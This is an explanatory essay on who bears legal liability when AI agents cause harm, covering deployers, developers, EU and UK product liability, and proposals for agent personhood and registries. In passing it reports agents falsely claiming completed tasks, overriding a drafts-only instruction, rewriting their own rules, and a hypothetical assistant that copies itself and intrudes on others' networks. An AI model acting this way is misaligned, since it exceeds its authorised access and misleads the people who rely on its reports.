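The UKJT concludes that existing principles of contract and tort will govern most AI harms, and that English law is flexible enough for the rest. Stevens & Bolton note that its statement is not binding. According to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*, the statement also considers the reverse case, in which a firm is liable for *not* using AI. If the yoghurt really was contaminated, a supermarket that had switched its agent off might have to justify that decision.

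Contract law covered automated transactions long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract for the party using it even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. If the Stockholm café were in the US, it would ordinarily have to pay for the eggs Mona ordered.

The law of mistake gives deployers only a limited way out of a contract their agent has made. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trading software that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the going rate. The court held that the platform had not been entitled to reverse the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That makes sense for software that follows fixed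 rules. But nobody wrote a rule for how the supermarket's agent should treat sour yoghurt, so a court would have to look elsewhere for the relevant knowledge, perhaps to the manager who set the agent's spending limit.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The standard example of deployer liability is a small claim about a plane ticket. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the week and was refused. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

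The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, though the tribunal put the total at C$1,630.36, so it appears to have awarded C$10 too little.)

According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many accounts attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline itself. Its own argument was, if anything, stranger, because it would also have covered its human staff.

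Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it did not produce and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal therefore never had to decide how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, a question that a better-prepared defendant would have made it answer.

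Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right. The ruling extends fairly easily to the supermarket's email, which is also a statement made in the business's name, but it is less useful to someone hit by a robot.

No ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to have decided who answers for an agent's own act, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* said in July 2026 that few AI liability cases had reached the courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two related American cases. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software, rather than the software itself, had acted as the employer's agent. The other case, California's lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents,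 was filed on 16 November 2026 and is undecided. It concerns a developer running its own agents.

### California's AB 316

In California, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, enacted by Assembly Bill 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026.

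The legislature banned this defence even though the Senate analysis acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with it. The analysis gives Air Canada as its only example of an attempt, relying on a news report that attributes the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The airline had not quite made that argument. The sponsors wanted to settle the point early so that victims would not have to wait decades for the courts to do it.

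Under the section, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence of comparative fault, meaning that someone else is partly to blame. The legislature clarified this in September 2025, after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, warned that a court might otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

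Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts called it "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate. A Californian supermarket could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue, based on much the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The section covers developers as well as users, so neither can blame the machine, though they can still blame each other. It doesn't create a new duty, so the supplier would still have to prove its case.

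### Three people with a claim against the shop

The customer with the upset stomach ate the yoghurt before the agent did anything, so her claim is mainly about product liability. A shopper who slips on a pot dropped by a robot has a more direct claim against the shop, which let machines work around customers and assigned nobody to stop them. She would have to prove that the shop was careless, but she could probably convince a court without much difficulty.

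The supplier's natural claim is defamation, because the shop's email told customers and journalists that the supplier had sold contaminated food. It can't easily claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, because it did not rely on the email. In England a trading company suing for defamation must also show serious financial loss, and truth is a complete defence. The claim would therefore depend largely on where the yoghurt went bad. If the supplier delivered a bad batch, the shop wins, even though its agent was mostly guessing. If the shop's own warm cabinet spoiled a good batch, the accusation is false even though the yoghurt was bad.

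The shop might argue that it did not publish the email because nobody there had read it. No court seems to have settled whether that argument works when an AI agent wrote the email. The reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests that it should fail, since the agent sent the email from the shop's account and on the shop's behalf.

Suppose the manager has told staff to do whatever the agent says, and the agent tells the employee on duty to help the robots clear the cabinet in a hurry. If the employee knocks somebody over, a person has committed the wrong, so ordinary vicarious liability applies. If the employee is injured, the shop owes a duty as an employer. It could hardly argue that the employee should have ignored the agent, because its manager had told staff to do the opposite.

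### What a deployer cannot foresee

Deployers object that they cannot predict what a model will do, or look inside it to find out. The UKJT's draft partly conceded this. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, it defined AI as autonomous technology, where "autonomous" was meant to cover unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control over the output. It seems harsh to hold a shop responsible for something that by definition it only partly controls.

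Blycha and colleagues reply that, in law, only the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. They cite, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, a boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. Likewise, the supermarket could have predicted that an agent with a mailing list might one day send something false and damaging, even though it could not have predicted that its agent would accuse this supplier on this morning. Blycha and colleagues add that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put deployers on notice.

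This reply is strong where the deployer had a simple way to limit the agent, as with the email, but weaker where the deployer took a sensible precaution and the agent acted despite it. Suppose the shop had told the agent to write drafts only, and it sent the email anyway. A large retailer with a technical department might be expected to know that an instruction is less reliable than software that blocks sending, but a family grocer would probably have believed the integrator. If "an agent may do something harmful" is enough to make harm foreseeable, then every harm an agent does is foreseeable, and the test no longer separates careful deployers from careless ones.

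Strict liability would hold deployers responsible whether or not they could have foreseen the harm. Blycha and colleagues regard its application to deployers as an open question, and warn that it would discourage firms from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure against the liability. They propose a legal registry for agents as part of the solution, so they have an interest in the warning being accepted.

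A more modest version of the deployer view is that the shop pays the supplier first, then tries to recover some of the money from the integrator or the developer. This lets the supplier collect from the one party it can easily identify. Ashurst lists warranties, indemnities and liability caps as the usual contractual tools for this. How fair the arrangement is depends on those contracts. A small shop that accepted a standard contract with a low cap may end up paying for somebody else's defect.

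### The deployer at home

The deployer view assumes that the deployer is an organisation with a manager, a lawyer and some money. But a person who lets an agent on their phone book a gym class is a deployer too. If the agent takes a stranger off the waiting list to make room, its user is in some sense the one who deployed it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a more serious hypothetical case, set in 2030. An assistant offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. It later offers to explain the technical details, but the user declines. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through the access points of neighbours and a defence contractor.

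The arguments for holding the supermarket responsible apply poorly to this user. The user chose the service and benefited from it, but the provider's defaults largely determined what the agent could do. The off switch was little use to someone who didn't know anything was wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the service at all, and notes that terms and conditions often transfer the risk to people who agreed to them "with only half a thought".

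The user would probably face less criminal liability than the FBI agents suggest. The main US hacking statute requires a person to access a system intentionally, but the user intended to get faster internet. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, raised this intent requirement before a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026, testifying that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents' acts. The same gap would help a company whose agent broke into a system without anyone intending it to, which is what worried Ohm.

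The standard of care gives private users some protection in a civil claim. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, and a reasonable person at home does not audit a router configuration. AB 316 contains no exception for private users, so a Californian could not plead that the agent acted alone, but could argue that nobody in their position would have foreseen what it did and that the developer was more at fault. A user who ignored repeated warnings or told the agent to get a result by any means could still fall short of the standard.

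Even if these defences fail, the victim may get nothing from the user, who may have no money. Careless drivers may also be unable to pay, so most countries require drivers to buy insurance. Few people who tap "Yes" on a phone are insured against the consequences, so the defence contractor's lawyers would probably start with the companies that built the assistant.

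## The view that developers and manufacturers must share liability

Only the companies that built the assistant can change how the model behaves. A supermarket can take the mailing list away from its agent or rewrite the agent's instructions, but it can't retrain the model so that it no longer infers a contaminated batch from one warm sensor and one sour yoghurt.

People who want developers to share liability also argue that developers can deal with problems that affect many users. Suppose 5,000 shops run agents on the same model, and the model tends to name a culprit when it writes an apology. Each shop sees one bad email at most and may dismiss it as bad luck, while the developer could find the tendency and remove it for every shop. The developer can also spread the cost. A £50,000 payment to a supplier might close a family grocer, but it comes to £10 each if 5,000 customers share it through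 higher prices.

The German government proposed extending product liability to software on the grounds that makers often keep enough control after a sale to prevent faults, through updates and connected services, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's summary of the bill, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A shop that uses robots cannot prevent some of their faults. Perlo and colleagues describe a "reality gap" between the simulations in which developers train robot models and the physical world. A shop manager has no way of knowing, for example, that the robots learned to steer only on simulated dry floors.

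On this view the shop stays liable too, and the difficulty is deciding who should bear how much.

### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and prevention, regardless of who is to blame. A party that has to pay for a harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. If the law makes a party pay for harm it cannot prevent, the accidents continue.

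American negligence law has a related formula, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Unlike Calabresi's test, which compares the parties, Hand's formula is applied to one party's conduct. Three different faults could have disrupted the supermarket's morning, and Calabresi's test gives a different answer for each.

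**A misread sensor.** The employee has known since the spring that the dairy sensor is unreliable, and a new one costs perhaps £40. The model developer can do very little, because a wrong temperature looks the same as a correct one. The shop is therefore the cheapest preventer, provided somebody there connects what the employee knows with what the agent does. The integrator made that less likely by never asking about the sensor. It could also have required a second reading before the agent acted, which might have taken an afternoon to build and would have protected all its customers. If the sensor was faulty when it left the factory, its manufacturer is the better candidate for cheapest preventer.

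Suppose the email falsely claims that the supplier has confirmed a fault at its plant. Assume, for illustration, that such a claim costs the supplier £50,000 and that the model makes one up once in every 1,000 messages. The expected loss is then £50 a message. Reading each message costs £2 of a manager's time and catches nine in ten of these claims, which saves an average of £45 a message, so the shop should read its emails.

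Now suppose the developer could halve the rate of invention by spending £1 million on retraining, and the 5,000 shops together send 120,000 such messages a year. If nobody reads the messages, retraining saves £25 a message, or £3 million a year, and recovers its cost in four months. If every shop reads them, the expected loss is already down to £5 a message, so retraining saves only £2.50 a message, or £300,000 a year, and takes more than three years to pay for itself. Whether the developer should retrain therefore depends on whether the shops already read the messages.

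In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff revised the test to place liability on whoever is best placed to weigh these costs and act on the result. The revised test favours making the developer liable for at least part of the loss. A shop in this example sends two such messages a month, so it would wait about forty years to see its first invention, while the developer could in principle count inventions across all its customers.

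The shop let its stock agent email the local press, which the job didn't require. The shop could have removed that access at no cost, so it should pay. But if the integrator's product came with emailing switched on, the integrator could have protected all 5,000 shops by changing one default.

The test needs figures that courts rarely have, such as the cost of retraining a model, and it can point to several parties for the same incident. It is more useful for deciding which kinds of fault a developer should answer for than for dividing damages in a particular case.

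### What the EU directive covers

Product liability is the main existing way to hold a developer or manufacturer responsible. It usually makes the maker strictly liable, so disputes are mainly about whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. A robot is plainly a product, but software has been harder to classify, partly because customers often pay for access to a service and never receive a copy.

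The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software is a product in the EU, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems are manufacturers. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as one that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, if they are within the manufacturer's control. It excludes information and free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

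A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some careless misuse, the effects of connected products, and any ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This largely rules out the defence that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. A warning that "outputs may be inaccurate" would not make an unsafe agent safe.

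The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The rule seems to suit AI models, since every copy of a model version is the same. If one shop's robots were proven to have a dangerous steering fault, someone injured by a robot running the same model in another shop might not have to prove the fault again.

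Manufacturers have two main defences. One is that the defect arose after the product went on sale, but they can't use it for software they still control. The other is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Developers have known for years that language models invent things, so this defence would be weak in the case of the false claim about the supplier's plant.

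The limits on recoverable losses matter most for the supermarket. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Can the victim recover under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective robot injures a shopper | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| The robot breaks her glasses | Yes |
| A fault in the cabinet's temperature software spoils food, which makes a customer ill | Yes |
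| The shop has to throw away the yoghurt | No, because the shop used it only for business |
| The supplier loses sales after the email | No, because this is purely financial loss and the supplier is a company |
| An agent deletes a firm's production database | No, because the data served a professional purpose |

The supplier, who probably suffered most that morning, gets nothing from the directive and would have to rely on national law, such as defamation or negligence. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

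### Who has passed it into law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Twelve others had started, and thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

Germany published its act on 27 October. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, and a vote was planned for 25 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Bulgaria was still consulting the public in November. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability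 Directive* (2026).

The delay affects injured people because they generally can't enforce a directive against a company until their state has passed it into law. In the meantime, they have to sue under the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

Older products stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An agent sold in 2025 could still come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

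The directive does not bind the UK, though Northern Ireland must apply it under the post-Brexit arrangements. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products too. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report is due late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

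### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and no general statute settles whether an AI system is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary published in 1998, defines products mainly as tangible goods, which leaves courts to decide how far software resembles them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but only over the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the issue. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

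Proving a design defect can also be harder in the US than in the EU. In many states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A safer saw guard is easy to describe, but an injured shopper would need an expert to explain how the developer could have trained a model differently and what the model would then have done worse.

On the other hand, American claimants have long had broad powers to demand documents and question witnesses before trial, and juries can award punitive damages. But American courts also usually refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss, so the supplier would be little better off, even under California's AB 316.

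### Driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are the most developed example of the law moving responsibility from a user to a company. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can't lawfully operate as self-driving until the government has authorised it. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Regulators can withdraw the authorisation, fine the company or require it to fix a problem.

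The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. That person still has to insure the vehicle, keep it roadworthy and take over when it issues a valid request. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the camera, the software or the map failed. The insurer can limit its liability if the owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, so owners remain responsible for installing these updates, which they are best placed to do.

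The 2018 rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving. The 2024 scheme needs further regulations, which the government aimed to have in place in the second half of 2027. The government also planned to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

California has taken a narrower step. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an apparently illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since 1 July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has allowed officers to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permits, so repeated notices could cost the company far more than a ticket. A notice doesn't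 compensate injured people, though it might give them some evidence.

Driverless cars are an easier case than shop agents in one respect, because a single company usually chooses the sensors, writes or approves the software, controls the updates and decides where the car may drive. In the supermarket, four firms supplied the parts and nobody had to take responsibility for the combination before it started work. The British idea of naming a responsible company in advance would help in the supermarket, at least for the robots, but it would be much harder to apply to every office agent with an email account.

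### Whose logs?

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. The driver had been using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla's servers. Few claimants could pay for that kind of search, and this case involved only one vehicle from one company.

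The records of the supermarket's morning are probably in five places:

- The shop or the cabinet's maker has the temperature history.
- The integrator has the log of the tools that the agent used.
- The model developer may have the text that went into and came out of the model.
- The robot manufacturer has the robots' movements and sensor data.
- The email provider has the message and its time of sending.

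Model developers often delete business customers' traffic after a few weeks, and some customers arrange for them to store none. Yet an injured person usually has three years to sue under the directive, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the liable company. By the time she sues, it may also be impossible to reproduce what the agent did, because a model chooses its words partly at random and the developer may have retired the version involved.

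An agent's own account of what it did can be unreliable. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers tested agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted that report.

When several firms are involved, each can blame another without lying. Suppose a robot hits a shopper. The manufacturer says the robot followed the route it received. The integrator blames the developer's model for proposing that route, and the developer blames the integrator's instruction to clear the shelf immediately.

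The directive gives the shopper several ways through this. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Under the German bill this could include design records, test materials and monitoring data, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

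- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a means of keeping logs that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the shopper only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

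If more than one company is liable, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. A company that sells the robots and software as one system is liable for defective components that it integrated. But if the shop bought the robots separately and connected them itself, their manufacturer may have only provided a socket, which does not count as consent to the connection. The shop might also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

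The directive's disclosure duty applies only to the parties to the case. If she sues only the robot manufacturer, it may not have the model developer's logs to disclose. The German act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But third parties can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and their refusal creates no presumption of a defect. So she would often do better to sue every company involved from the start.

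### What the developer cannot see

Developers object that they don't know what a customer has told an agent to do or which tools the customer has connected to it. *Agents of Chaos* describes this split, in which the model's provider shapes an agent through training and system-level limits, while the agent's owner shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and settings.

Under the directive, a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The developer would therefore have a good defence if the integrator told the model to treat any complaint as proof of contamination, but a weaker one if the model invented a supplier's confession while following sensible instructions.

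Developers also have access to more than the objection suggests. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the customer's instructions with every request. Privacy terms may rightly stop staff from reading them, but the developer can still test its model on the kinds of instructions that shops typically write. The objection is stronger when a developer releases a model for others to run on their own machines, because the developer doesn't receive their instructions.

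Sometimes neither side wrote the instruction that led to the harm. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, a free open-source program, and could edit their own operating instructions. A home user whose agent has rewritten its own rules might have no claim against the volunteers behind such a program, because the directive excludes non-commercial software. The user would then have to claim against the company that sold access to the model, which could argue that its model was not the defective part.

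A deployer can also become a manufacturer by changing the product. A firm that trains an AI system on its own data could be making a substantial modification, according to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*. Treating the firm as a manufacturer seems fair if the training made the system dangerous. The firm can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it didn't change.

### Contracts that push liability back

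Standard terms for business software often limit the seller's liability to what the customer paid over the past year. They may also exclude lost profits and require customers to cover claims that arise from their use of the software. A large retailer can negotiate these terms, but a family grocer has to accept them as written. If the supermarket pays its integrator £200 a month, such a cap would limit its recovery to £2,400, however much it owes the supplier.

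Such terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, and the injured shopper never signed the integrator's contract. Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to her. Once she has been paid, the companies can use contracts to decide who bears the final cost. The directive lets a small software maker and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't try to recover the money from the software maker.

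The objection that contracts defeat shared liability therefore mostly fails for personal injuries, though it mostly holds for other losses. The supermarket's payment to the supplier is a business loss outside the directive, so the contract's liability cap will usually apply unless a court finds it unfair. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in one side's standard terms, but the supermarket would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether they would do so here. To make developers bear part of such losses, a legislature would have to restrict these caps as well as create new claims.

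### Whether liability deters useful products

At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce argued that the bill lacked procedural safeguards for trade secrets, which could make products more expensive and make Germany a worse place to do business (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). Parliament later added a procedure in which an independent expert examines sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side can see it.

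Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, told the same hearing that disclosure could also prevent lawsuits, since a company with good evidence has a reason to show it early to discourage a claimant who would lose. Unclear liability can also deter companies from using AI. In a survey by the German digital association Bitkom, cited by Computer Weekly, 53% of companies named legal hurdles and uncertainty as the biggest obstacle to using AI, though the figure doesn't separate liability from other legal concerns.

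Medical implants provide better evidence. Around 1990, after the maker of a defective jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on its defense. It and other suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patenting in implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Congress protected such suppliers in 1998.

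A model developer could react in the same way and refuse to serve firms that build robots or medical tools, which would hurt small integrators first. This risk is a good reason to keep the defence for component makers and to apply it early enough to spare them years of litigation, but a weaker reason to exempt model developers altogether. DuPont sold a general-purpose material and had no part in designing the implant, while a model developer supplies the part of the agent that determines what it does, and can change that part after the first complaint.

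## The view that agents need legal standing or insurance of their own

A victim can recover from the deployer or the developer only if one of them is identifiable, legally liable and able to pay. Some writers expect AI agents to cause a good deal of harm in cases where neither meets all three conditions. One group would let people sue the agent itself, which would pay from its own funds. Another would leave the agent's legal status unchanged and have a deposit, an insurer or a shared fund compensate victims. Much of this writing starts from an argument about blame that predates language models.

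### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. His argument, with a step that others have filled in, goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine has enough of either, because its behaviour depends on what it learns later.
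3. So when that behaviour causes harm, neither the maker nor the user is to blame.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
5. Some harms therefore have no one to blame.

Robert Sparrow defends the fourth step in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commanding officer did not control its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so no one could punish it. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so society would have to live with the gap.

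The second step needs some changes to fit the supermarket. The model behind its agent probably doesn't learn from one morning to the next, because the developer stopped changing it after training. It is still unpredictable, because nobody can work out in advance how it will respond to a warm sensor reading and a complaint. The claim about foresight therefore holds, but the claim about control is weaker, since the shop decided what the agent could access.

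Many critics reject the first step. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car and doesn't foresee hitting a particular cyclist, but people still blame him because he knew he was tired and kept driving. In the same way, the manager's mistake would be switching on the emailing feature months earlier. Blycha and colleagues make the same point in legal terms in their argument about foreseeable kinds of harm.

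This reply moves the blame to an earlier decision, so it fails when that decision was reasonable. The family grocer who told the agent only to write drafts doesn't deserve much blame for the email. It seems right to concede that a few harms will be nobody's fault, as is already true of some harms without machines, such as a crash caused by a driver's first, unexpected heart attack.

Victims can be compensated even when nobody can be blamed, though Matthias did not separate the two and thought that makers would escape legal liability as well. The US has a programme that pays people for certain vaccine injuries whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar scheme could pay the supplier, but it could not provide someone to be angry with, which some victims also want.

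### Agents without an owner

Victims are harder to compensate when there is nobody to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. An owner might also hide behind shell companies, or the code might come from volunteers in a dozen countries. Leibo and colleagues expect such cases to become common but don't estimate how common. METR's catalogue of incidents is little help in estimating this, because an ownerless agent would rarely appear in companies' reports or METR's own tests.

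Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, and this power doesn't depend on anyone believing that the ship is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can separate, so a legislature could make an agent answerable for its debts without giving it a vote. A court could then seize the agent's operating capital or the registration that allows it to trade.

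One weakness of the comparison is that a ship is worth money, whereas an agent's software may be a copy of something anyone can download. If the agent's account is empty, arresting it stops further harm but pays the victim nothing. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave for doing business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern version would require agents to have registered capital or insurance.

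Leibo and colleagues argue that requiring every agent to have a named owner is not enough, because owners die or disappear, and those who remain may argue that they did not foresee or directly control the agent's decision. The first problem is real, but legislatures can fix the second, and California has partly done so by barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The paper's four writers are all affiliated with Google DeepMind, which develops models, and they assume that model providers are already accountable. People who want developers to share liability would say that this accountability is still missing.

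### A registered human or an agent with money

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two approaches without choosing between them. Under the first, every agent that makes a contract must be registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does. They point out that the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid. Agency law also usually limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority, and it is hard to say what lies outside the authority of an agent told to "go make $1 million".

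The second route is to give the agent legal personality, as corporations have. The agent could sue and defend lawsuits in its own name, and it would own assets that a court could seize. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal the following year. In 2020 the Parliament said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

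Blycha and colleagues also propose a register, but theirs would list agents as legal objects attached to an identified person, which is closer to registering a car than a company.

### Which agent did it?

A court cannot penalise an agent without first identifying it. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection, some of the AI systems involved no longer exist by the time the FBI calls.

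Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each act to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. To show why thick identity is needed, they give the example of a shop employee who commits murder. The law may hold the employer liable, but it would be perverse to let the employee go free, since the employee could have prevented the killing simply by not committing it. An agent's owner is in the employer's position, because the owner cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent.

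They use a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the right target for a penalty depends on what the twins want. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds and give Betty her savings before a court can take them, so the law has to punish both.

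Nobody can tell from agents' software alone whether they are working together. Two copies of the same model may be rivals if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, and systems from three different companies may be working as one.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Its owners would be listed on a public register. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate, and the law would treat anything done under that certificate as the company's own act. The AI in charge could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100.

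The A-corp's inventors expect financial pressure to group AIs by shared goals, so nobody has to work out which AIs share one. An AI needs computing power to do anything, so it will be careful about sharing control of the account that pays for it. If it shares control with an AI that has other aims, that AI will spend the money on them, and A-corps that often make this mistake will go broke. Those that survive should behave like single agents with something to lose. Arbel and colleagues think the law would eventually have to require agents that act in public to register, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the AI.

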